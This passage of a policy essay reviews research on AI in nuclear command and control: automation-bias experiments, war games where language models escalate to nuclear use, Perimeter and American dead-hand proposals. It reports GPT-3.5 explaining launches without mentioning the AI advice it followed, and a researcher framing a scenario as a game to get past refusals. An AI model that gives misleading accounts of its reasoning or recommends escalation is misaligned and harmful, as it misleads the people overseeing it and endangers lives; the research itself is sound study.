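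Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and further knowledge corrects this. The effect is modest, with a difference of nine percentage points between the highest and lowest rates.

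The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so changing an answer to follow advice was often sensible. To find automation bias, researchers have to look at what people do when the advice is wrong.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. The comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could tell when the advice was wrong. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. The AI was right in about half of those rounds, so the estimated rates when it was wrong were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

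The cadets were also better at recognizing aircraft, but the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. Military training might explain the gap, but the experiment cannot show this because the two groups differed in other ways and took the test three years apart. The cadets did pay attention to useful information, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had finished its testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference.

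Rejecting good advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. Psychologists call this error algorithm aversion. In the aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues report it in about 45% of rounds for both groups, but this probably overstates people's distrust. The number of rounds they analyzed matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include rounds in which a participant had already answered correctly and had no reason to change the answer.

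This task resembles air defense or intelligence sorting more than missile warning. Participants could compare the aircraft with a guide to its wings and tail, so the experiment is better evidence about tasks where people can verify the AI's answer.

### An AI that has always been right

*AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a smaller experiment that did involve a nuclear warning. In it, 113 people went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some participants saw only the indicators. The others also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had manipulated it.

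After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. Some of the participants with AI had received reliable assessments every time, while the others had once received a clearly excessive warning. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of a launch and recommended a preemptive strike.

| Participants | Launched in the fifth crisis | Approximate number of people |
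|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI that had always been reliable | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The numbers of people in the last column are inferred from the percentages and the total of 113. The experiment was small. With 11 launches among 35 people, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 48%. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise. Tao also didn't test the same advice from a human, so the participants might have deferred to any confident adviser with a good record.

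Even so, the experiment is closer than the aircraft task to the situation that worries analysts of early warning. It suggests how a risk estimate can lead to a launch even when a human makes the final decision. Across the five crises, people tended to launch once they thought the chance of an attack was above roughly 61%. The AI's estimate was higher, so anyone who adopted it would probably launch.

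Seeing the AI fail once seems to have removed the effect. This is encouraging because a military could include such failures in training at little cost. The result also fits a research review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. But Tao did not test whether the same training would make people ignore a correct AI warning.

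Real warning officers would also have different experience with the AI than Tao's participants, who learned after each crisis whether an attack had come. In peacetime, officers see only false alarms. An officer who had watched an AI correctly dismiss hundreds of them might trust it when it wrongly dismissed a real attack. Tao's experiment tested only the opposite error, in which the AI wrongly reports an attack.

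### Officers and recommendations to strike

Israeli military personnel showed more distrust of AI than deference to it in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross that used a replica of a real AI system for supporting targeting decisions. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 participants. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He says he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

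Tao's result and the Israeli one are compatible because Tao compared people who had AI advice with people who had no advice, while the Israeli experiment compared AI advice with human advice. People might follow a confident AI quite often and a confident human even more often. If so, replacing a human analyst with an AI would not necessarily increase deference, but giving a recommendation to staff who had previously judged the raw data themselves could increase it.

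The extra detail might help an officer judge whether a recommendation is sound, or it might just make the recommendation more persuasive. Tao also ran the crisis test on two early language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that their explanations could mislead. GPT-3.5 launched in none of its ten runs without AI advice and in nine of ten when a reliable AI recommended a strike. In five of those nine launches, it explained its decision by describing the warning data as high-risk and did not mention the AI's advice. An officer who read such an explanation would think that the model had judged the data independently. Both models are now old, and ten runs is a small sample.

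The Israeli experiment also tested decisions one at a time. Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a more serious problem than deference. In his example, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. He argues that armed forces would then attack many targets they would once have left alone, even if people judged every recommendation carefully. He presents this as a theoretical argument.

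Few experiments study officers who might one day advise leaders. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic-level decisions. The survey used a conjoint design, which varies several features of an imagined system to see which ones affect people's answers. The officers' trust depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations, so they probably don't trust AI unconditionally. But officers who describe sensible standards in a survey may not apply them in the middle of the night with only a few minutes to decide.

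### When leaders doubt their own command system

War games can show how groups respond to a problem in NC3, because teams have to discuss a crisis and agree on a plan. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. The researchers varied whether a team had a way to hack the rival's NC3 and whether it learned that its own NC3 was vulnerable to hacking, so teams faced one, both or neither of these conditions.

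The games gave little support to many scholars' fear that a vulnerable country would strike early, before it lost control of its weapons. Schneider and colleagues found a greater danger in teams that could hack the rival's NC3. These teams became overconfident and chose more aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. A secondary danger came from teams that worried about their own NC3. Some gave lower-level commanders advance authority to launch nuclear weapons, or relied on automation to launch them.

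The game tested cyber weaknesses, not AI advice, and the players did not have to live with the consequences of automating a launch. It still connects network security and launch, two tasks with very different ratings, because doubts about communications led some players to automate launch. If AI made the network more secure, leaders would have less reason to automate launch, but if an AI system repeatedly warned of intrusions during a crisis, they might have more. Schneider and colleagues studied the country that automates its weapons, whereas survey experiments such as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) test how people react to another country's automated threats.

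### Language models as leaders

Early simulations with language models produced frequent and unpredictable escalation. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, with eight copies of each playing the leaders of eight invented countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the design, a 14-day simulated crisis in which the models chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiating to starting a war. Every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of the simulation, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their responses. That game had no nuclear options, so it provides little direct evidence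 about nuclear use.

Much more capable models also escalated in a tournament run by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one. Payne scored each action for the analysis but did not show the scores to the models.

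Models used nuclear weapons in most games. Claude reached at least tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes on military targets in the disputed region, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice.

GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. But if time pressure caused the difference, a test without a deadline could make a model look safer than it would be during a missile warning.

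No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks also rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level.

Payne's game is a poor guide to how a model would advise a president. It had winners and losers, and Payne's instructions described each country's leader, one of them as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Some of the aggression may therefore have come from the models playing their assigned parts. The models also chose the actions themselves, with no staff to question them, so the game comes closest to testing AI with launch authority.

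### Language models as advisers

Two studies from August 2026 asked models for advice instead. They gave very different pictures of how readily a model recommends nuclear weapons.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers, from CSIS and Scale AI, placed different real countries in each scenario and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They gave every version to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its responses and threatening it in 8% to 22%, depending on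 the model.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a scenario with far fewer reasons for restraint. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country against one that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent presented the scenario as an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians, ethics or suffering. Touchent tested the models with the country losing, level and comfortably ahead, running each situation 30 times per model in each of four languages.

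Four of the models recommended a launch in at least 83% of runs in every situation and language, even when their side was about to win without one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a launch less often. In English, it did so in 90% of runs when its side was losing and in none when its side was level or ahead.

GPT-5.2 took part in Payne's tournament and in both of these studies.

| Study | GPT-5.2's role | How often it chose or recommended nuclear use |
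|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leading a nuclear superpower through a long crisis | 17% of games without a deadline; 100% of games with one |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommending one of five actions to a real country | Under 2% of responses |
| Touchent | Advising a country that could not suffer retaliation, in a game it was expected to win | 93% to 100% of runs |

Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Payne counted games, which lasted about 16 turns on average and gave a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. If a model had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, independently of the other turns, the chance that it would do so at least once in 16 turns would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. Repetition explains some of the difference, but not a rate of 64% or more. The rest presumably comes from the scenarios, the instructions and the available actions.

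This calculation also makes the rate of under 2% less reassuring. Staff might consult an adviser dozens of times in a long crisis, and one recommendation to use nuclear weapons could matter even if they rejected it.

The more basic problem for decision support is that a model can give different advice on the same facts. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear action in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows random variation. Less randomness might make the answers more consistent but would not improve them. Gemini, the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, also recommended nuclear use most often.

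A president who receives a single briefing would not see how the model's answers vary between runs. An aide could also ask the model several times and pass on the answer they preferred. One safeguard would be to run the same question many times and show leaders the distribution of answers. This would reveal disagreement between runs, although all the runs could still make the same mistake.

The models' recommendations also depended on which country they advised. Averaged across the models, 31% of responses recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States. This gap might reflect bias or real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their design. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect,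 raising the share for three of the eight models by about 4 to 8 percentage points.

Language made a larger difference in some of Touchent's tests. When its side was comfortably ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, although the facts of the crisis had not changed. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. A military that tested a model with one set of instructions could therefore get very different advice after a seemingly minor edit.

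Claude Sonnet's recommendations also varied with what it wrote before making them. In the English runs where its side was ahead, it recommended a launch in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral terms or mentioned human costs, and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent cannot say whether this reasoning caused the restraint. But the result gives some support to Hruby and Miller's worry about software that optimizes an attack without making anyone consider its effects. Leaving casualties out of a briefing might change the model's advice as well as the president's view of it.

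Both studies used much simpler tasks than a real staff would give an AI. Touchent's scenario removed the risk of retaliation, the main deterrent to nuclear use. The scenarios by Jensen and colleagues did not let a model request more information, consult allies or send a private message. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses. Most of the alternatives they proposed resembled an existing option with conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Jensen and colleagues also had no answers from human experts for comparison, so their results cannot show whether the models were more or less willing than people to threaten nuclear force.

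### Could AI help leaders understand escalation?

AI might still be useful in a crisis despite these results. Leaders have to guess how an adversary will interpret each move, often from incomplete intelligence. Agahi argues that AI could combine information from many sources to give officials a clearer understanding of a threat, though it may miss the political and military context. AI might also simulate a crisis many times, as Hruby and Miller suggested. Payne considers simulation with AI a powerful tool for strategic analysis, provided researchers calibrate it against what they know about human reasoning.

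Payne's tournament gives some support to this idea. The models' detailed assessments of their opponents often matched how the opponents behaved. In one game, Claude recognized that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack and chose to de-escalate. The models also appear to know a good deal about real countries. Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of responses by hand, and a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

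The models did not reliably avoid escalation even when they understood it. In another of Payne's games, Claude described a dangerous spiral toward nuclear war and then escalated sharply, arguing that backing down would make it look weak. A leader who wanted only a recommendation would have received a well-informed argument for escalating.

The forecasts were also too imprecise for some nuclear decisions. The models' average errors ranged from 85 to 149 points on Payne's scale, which runs up to 1,000. Only 95 points separate major conventional operations (80) from nuclear posturing (175), so a model making an average error could predict conventional fighting when the opponent was about to send a nuclear signal. The largest errors came in games with deadlines, when previously restrained opponents suddenly escalated, which is when a president would most need an accurate forecast.

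One of those mistakes suggests that the models are more useful when people read their full assessments, not just their forecasts. Near the end of a 12-turn game, Claude was winning and GPT-5.2 had made nuclear threats without carrying them out. Claude wrote that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but it forecast only a demonstration of nuclear force. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A staff officer who had read the whole assessment, rather than only the forecast, might have prepared for the worse outcome.

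AI therefore looks more useful for suggesting possibilities than for predicting which one will happen. Staff could ask a model how an adversary might misread a planned exercise and check the answers against intelligence and with experts on that country. This would take hours or days. During a missile warning, a president would have only a few minutes and would probably see just a short summary, which might omit the possibilities that made the analysis useful.

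Even this limited role needs testing with people. Payne's models were predicting other models, and success at that does not show that they could predict the Russian or Chinese government. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models make decisions together, and the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments to support war games that study how AI influences real decision-makers. A useful experiment would give experienced officers the same crisis with an AI briefing, a briefing written by people or no briefing. Some briefings of both kinds would contain a serious error. Researchers could then see whether AI helped the officers understand the crisis, and whether officers were more likely to miss an error in an AI briefing than in one written by people.

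## Automated launch: the arguments and the survey evidence

A few writers would let software order a retaliatory strike. Hruby and Miller rated this the riskiest use of AI on their chart, and most other analysts would forbid it. Defenders of the idea reply that a president may soon have too little time to respond to an attack, and that an enemy is less likely to strike if it expects retaliation even after killing the president. The Soviet Union built a system partly on this reasoning.

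### Perimeter

Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, grew out of the Soviet fear of "decapitation", a strike that would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear took hold in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews made for the Pentagon, former Communist Party defense official Vitalii Kataev said the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

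The best-known account of how Perimeter worked comes from Yarynich, who helped build it. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* lists the steps. Officials first had to switch the system on in a crisis. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors then watched for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system tried to contact political and military leaders. If it could not reach them, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, according to a Wired article quoted in *The Doomsday Machine* (2009). Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes three officers in the bunker, who would launch small command rockets. These would fly across the country and launch the remaining Soviet missiles.

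Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the officers were necessary. Varfolomei Korobushin, once responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said in 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the command rockets and that nobody would need to push a button. When the interviewer asked about accidental triggers such as earthquakes, Korobushin answered that the system was off and would be turned on only in a crisis, which does not explain what would prevent an accident during a crisis.

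Another general, Danilevich, said the Soviets had explored automatic triggers but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several other officials said the automatic version had entered service for use in crises (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). The officials therefore disagree about the automatic trigger, but the interviews give less reason to doubt that a crew could launch the command rockets by hand.

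Perimeter may also have been meant to restrain Soviet leaders. Two of Wired's sources, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said its purpose was to keep an overeager leader from launching too early. A leader who knows that retaliation is guaranteed can wait when a warning is doubtful. This would work even if the system stayed secret, but the system could deter an enemy only if the enemy knew about it.

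### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need an automated system because warning times were shrinking. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin quoted a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might give no usable warning. Lowther and McGiffin feared that an enemy who expected the president to run out of time might risk a surprise attack.

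They considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles moved by road and rail, but it would have to accept many American deaths before responding. It could strike first if intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own fast missiles near its adversaries, in the hope that shared danger would lead to arms control. The fourth option was AI that would detect an attack, choose one of the responses the president had approved in advance, and direct forces to carry it out.

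Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged serious problems, including that a program cannot learn nuclear war by fighting it repeatedly, as it can learn Go by playing. After heavy criticism, Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, stressed that AI had been only one of four options. He also argued that critics demanded perfection from machines but not from people, who make mistakes under stress, and that AI's limits in 2019 might not last. He was right about the pace of progress, although the shortage of real data remains.

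The proposal became firmer and more detailed in 2024. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) proposes that each new president work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind the president of the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorize the chosen response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch.

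This answers part of the objection that a machine would be making the decision. A president who had spent days considering a response might choose better than one who had never rehearsed and had less than ten minutes to decide. But the president would have chosen a response to an imagined attack, and the software would decide whether the real attack was similar enough to trigger it.

Lowther and McGiffin would also have several algorithms of different designs perform each function, and would call in a human if the algorithms disagreed. As with sensors, this reduces false alarms only to the extent that the algorithms' errors are unrelated. It would also refer some real attacks to people who, by Lowther and McGiffin's own account, might not have time to assess them. If five algorithms each recognized 99% of real attacks, independently of one another, all five would agree in about 95% of attacks,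 and a human would have to resolve the other 5%.

### The replies

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputed the premise in *Whither Skynet?* (2019). He pointed out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more time. Leaders might not know where the vehicles would land, but they could count how many were coming. Russia's Poseidon torpedo can threaten ports but not STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but O'Brien noted that they had been one for decades.

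O'Brien thought automated sorting of intelligence would be invaluable in cases like that of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk*. In 1962, American intelligence photographed the ship at a nuclear storage site and later in Cuba, but analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. O'Brien objected, however, to letting software make the launch decision, because an adversary would feed it false data before a war and destroy its sensors during one. Unlike a Go program, which always has the full board position, a launch system would have to interpret missing data. A satellite's silence might mean an attack on the satellite, a broken link or the start of a nuclear war.

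He also listed cheaper ways to guarantee retaliation, including mobile command posts and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. Missile submarines could carry a "letter of last resort", sealed orders for a captain who has lost contact with the government. A letter, like an American dead hand, lets a leader decide in advance, but the captain has time to find out what has happened before acting.

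The case for speed also depends on how much the United States would lose by waiting. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survive a first strike. If the simulations are right, a president who waited would still have some of these missiles as well as the submarines.

### Deciding during the attack

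James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and later served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a way to relieve the time pressure without automating the decision. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) wanted to keep a president from launching because of a false alarm or never responding to a real attack because of uncertainty. Under his "decide under attack" option, the president could order a response that would begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving silo-based missiles. The president would cancel the order if the alarm proved false, but the forces would carry it out if the attack was real and killed the president.

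Winnefeld set the delay in hours and did not require proof of an explosion. Falcone and colleagues extended the idea by making the response wait for more evidence, such as agreement among additional sensors or confirmation that weapons had landed. In a large attack on the United States, confirmed detonations would prove the warning was real but would not always identify the attacker, so the extra hours would still matter.

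| Arrangement | When leaders decide | What leads to a launch | Last human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, in Yarynich's account | When they switch it on | A nuclear explosion and loss of contact with leaders | Officers in the bunker |
| Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode | In peacetime, then when they switch it on | Software detects an attack that fits a scenario | None, unless the algorithms disagree |
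| Decide under attack | After the warning | The delay passes and nobody cancels the order | The president or a successor |

By this comparison, the American proposal is riskier than the Soviet system in one respect. In Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, a convincing false warning might be enough to trigger a launch. A false radar track could not have met Perimeter's conditions, which included signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.

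Winnefeld's option resembles a dead hand in that silence after the order leads to a launch. He conceded that a false alarm could still cause a war if the president ordered a response and then lost the ability to cancel it, but he thought this combination extremely unlikely in peacetime. Falcone and colleagues identified a more worrying version, in which an attacker fakes signals across several systems and then cuts communications. They argued that a fake attack would leave most communications intact, so the president would have other ways to cancel the order.

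### Why giving up choice strengthens a threat

A nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate is hard to make credible, because carrying it out could be suicidal. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, compared such a confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, because the other driver then knows that swerving is the only way to avoid a crash.

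An automated launch system would let leaders commit to a nuclear threat by giving up the choice of whether to carry it out. Leaders can already raise the risk of nuclear war by putting forces on high alert or giving officers authority to fire, but a person still has to choose to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that a computer makes the threat more believable because it does not take the consequences of carrying it out into account unless someone has programmed it to.

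Automating a launch strengthens the threat by making the launch harder to call off, which also makes an error harder to stop. A leader who can call off a launch after a false alarm can also call it off after a real provocation, and the adversary knows this. An override would restore some safety, but also some of the adversary's doubt that the launch would go ahead. The designers could keep the override secret, but an adversary might still suspect that it existed. Better sensors would reduce errors without removing this trade-off.

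Perimeter and the American proposal were both meant to deter a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, are more worried about offensive use of automated launch. A government could seize territory and announce that its computers would launch if anyone intervened. This would let it protect a conquest with nuclear threats, which are often hard to believe when a human leader makes them for that purpose.

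### Three experiments in Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments, first described in *Out of the Loop Again*. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, a Russian AI system will launch automatically if early warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

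In the first experiment, participants read sentences stating that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed those sentences from the second experiment because the wording might have exaggerated the difference. The third experiment used the milder wording with members of Parliament (MPs). Each MP read both versions, in random order, because the sample was small.

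| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO acts | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for NATO action | Lower | No statistically significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

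Automation made the threat more believable to the public but had a less consistent effect on whether people would defy it. In the first experiment, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the threat Putin controlled. But 42% to 47% supported defying the threat, depending on the version.

The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They thought nuclear use equally likely in both versions but were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in control, and that uncertainty about a catastrophe made them cautious. Backing down might also have been easier to justify to voters if MPs could point to an unprecedented machine. The experiment did not test either explanation.

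Fear of an accident does not necessarily make a threat more effective. Let *p* be the chance of a nuclear strike if the target defies the threat, *q* the chance if it complies, *L* the loss from a strike and *c* the cost of giving in. Complying is worthwhile, on this simple view, when:

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*

In the first experiment, automation raised the public's average estimate of *p* by 12.3 points and of *q* by slightly more than 13. The difference between them hardly changed, so automation gave people no clear extra reason to comply. They still became more opposed to NATO action. They may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off if NATO backed down, or they may have reacted to the overall danger without comparing the two risks. To benefit from the fear of accidents, an aggressor would have to promise convincingly to turn the system off afterward.

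### From a survey to a crisis

The researchers randomly assigned the versions in the public experiments and randomized the order in which MPs saw them, so the results are good evidence that automation itself changed some answers. Public reactions can also matter to leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an experiment in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it.

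But the scenario's participants were told as fact that the system was on. In a real crisis, whether it was on would be the dominant question, and a government would have only a claim from Moscow and perhaps some disputed intelligence. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that this uncertainty could weaken the threat, and they recommend studying it. Bluffing would cost much less than building the system, so adversaries would have reason to doubt such claims.

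The participants also answered alone, without classified briefings or allies to consult, and their answers had no real consequences. MPs are closer to power than the public, but few would have a direct say in such a decision. Participants who read both versions might have guessed what the researchers were comparing, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that supports this method. All three experiments involved Britain and Russia, and people in a country that did not fear Russia, or had no treaty obligation to Estonia, might respond differently.

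The experiments also don't show that a leader would choose to automate a launch. They measured the reactions of people facing the threat, whereas the leader making it would have to give up personal control and accept the risk of an accident. The war games described earlier are better evidence on that choice, since some teams turned to automation when they doubted their own command system. A head of government would probably feel some temptation to automate, but nobody has measured how strong it would be.

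### If the machine were reliable

Several objections to automated launch are technical. In criticism reported by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College stressed the risk of an accidental launch. O'Brien's worries about deceptive data and lost sensors are also partly technical. Engineers could reduce all these risks, and Lowther was right that a weakness of AI in one year is poor evidence about its abilities ten years later. But proving that the risks had become small enough would be much harder, given the limits of testing described earlier.

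Even a machine that never mistook a false alarm for an attack could respond to a real attack in a way the president would not want. The attack might come from a rogue commander or consist of a single missile aimed at a remote base, and the enemy's leaders might be on the phone offering to stop. In such cases, the president might prefer a smaller response than the one chosen in peacetime, or no response at all.

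O'Brien adds that a computer cannot be held accountable for killing millions of people. Lowther and McGiffin can correctly reply that the president who approved the response would be accountable, but that president would have had no chance to reconsider. The National Interest's *Americans Shouldn't Doubt the Nuclear Chain of Command* predicts that technology will permit some automation of warning and response, but argues that the president must keep sole authority over nuclear use. That argument is about who has the right to decide, so showing that an automated system makes fewer errors would not refute it.

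A reliable automated launch system could also make coercion more tempting. Fear of an accident is one reason for an aggressor to leave such a system off. If the aggressor's leaders trusted it to launch only under the conditions they had set, they could switch it on to protect a conquest with less risk to themselves. The danger of a deliberate nuclear threat would then grow as the technology improved.

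The argument that automation is unnecessary is less permanent. The United States can wait because its submarines would probably survive an attack, but it could lose that advantage if submarine tracking improved. A country with few weapons and one vulnerable capital has a stronger reason to want guaranteed retaliation. According to the introduction to ChinaTalk's discussion, Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. In Yarynich's account of Perimeter, however, the system automatically transferred authority to officers in a bunker, who could still refuse to launch. A country that wants guaranteed retaliation could therefore automate the transfer of authority without automating the launch.

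Today's technical risks are enough to justify the ban on automated launch. It would be justified even without them, because a reliable machine would still commit a country to a response before its leaders knew what they were responding to. For the United States, manual mode would provide most of what Lowther and McGiffin want, including faster warning and a president who has thought about the options beforehand. Automatic mode would help only when the president cannot act in time, and submarines or a delayed order could cover most of those cases without letting software start a nuclear war.

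## Past incidents in which a fault crossed from one task to another

Rating AI task by task assumes that a fault in a supporting task, such as testing software or relaying messages, won't spread to other tasks. Past incidents can test this assumption, although none involved machine learning. The table shows where each fault began, how far it spread and what stopped it.

| Incident | Where the fault began | How it spread | Farthest point it reached | What stopped it |
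|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, United States | Software testing | Computers shared with early warning | Fighters and a command plane took off | Data direct from the sensors |
| June 1980, United States | Communications | Test messages in the format of attack reports | Bomber crews started their engines | Data direct from the sensors; displays that disagreed |
| RYaN, Soviet Union, early 1980s | Intelligence sorting | Assessments that reached leaders | Strategic warning; possibly a nuclear alert | Unclear |
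| January 1995, Russia | Communications | A notice that did not reach radar crews | The president's nuclear briefcase | Tracking of the rocket |
| August 2007, United States | Weapons handling | It did not spread | Weapons handling | A ground crew noticed the warheads |
| September 1983, Soviet Union | Early warning | It did not spread | Early warning | A duty officer's judgment |

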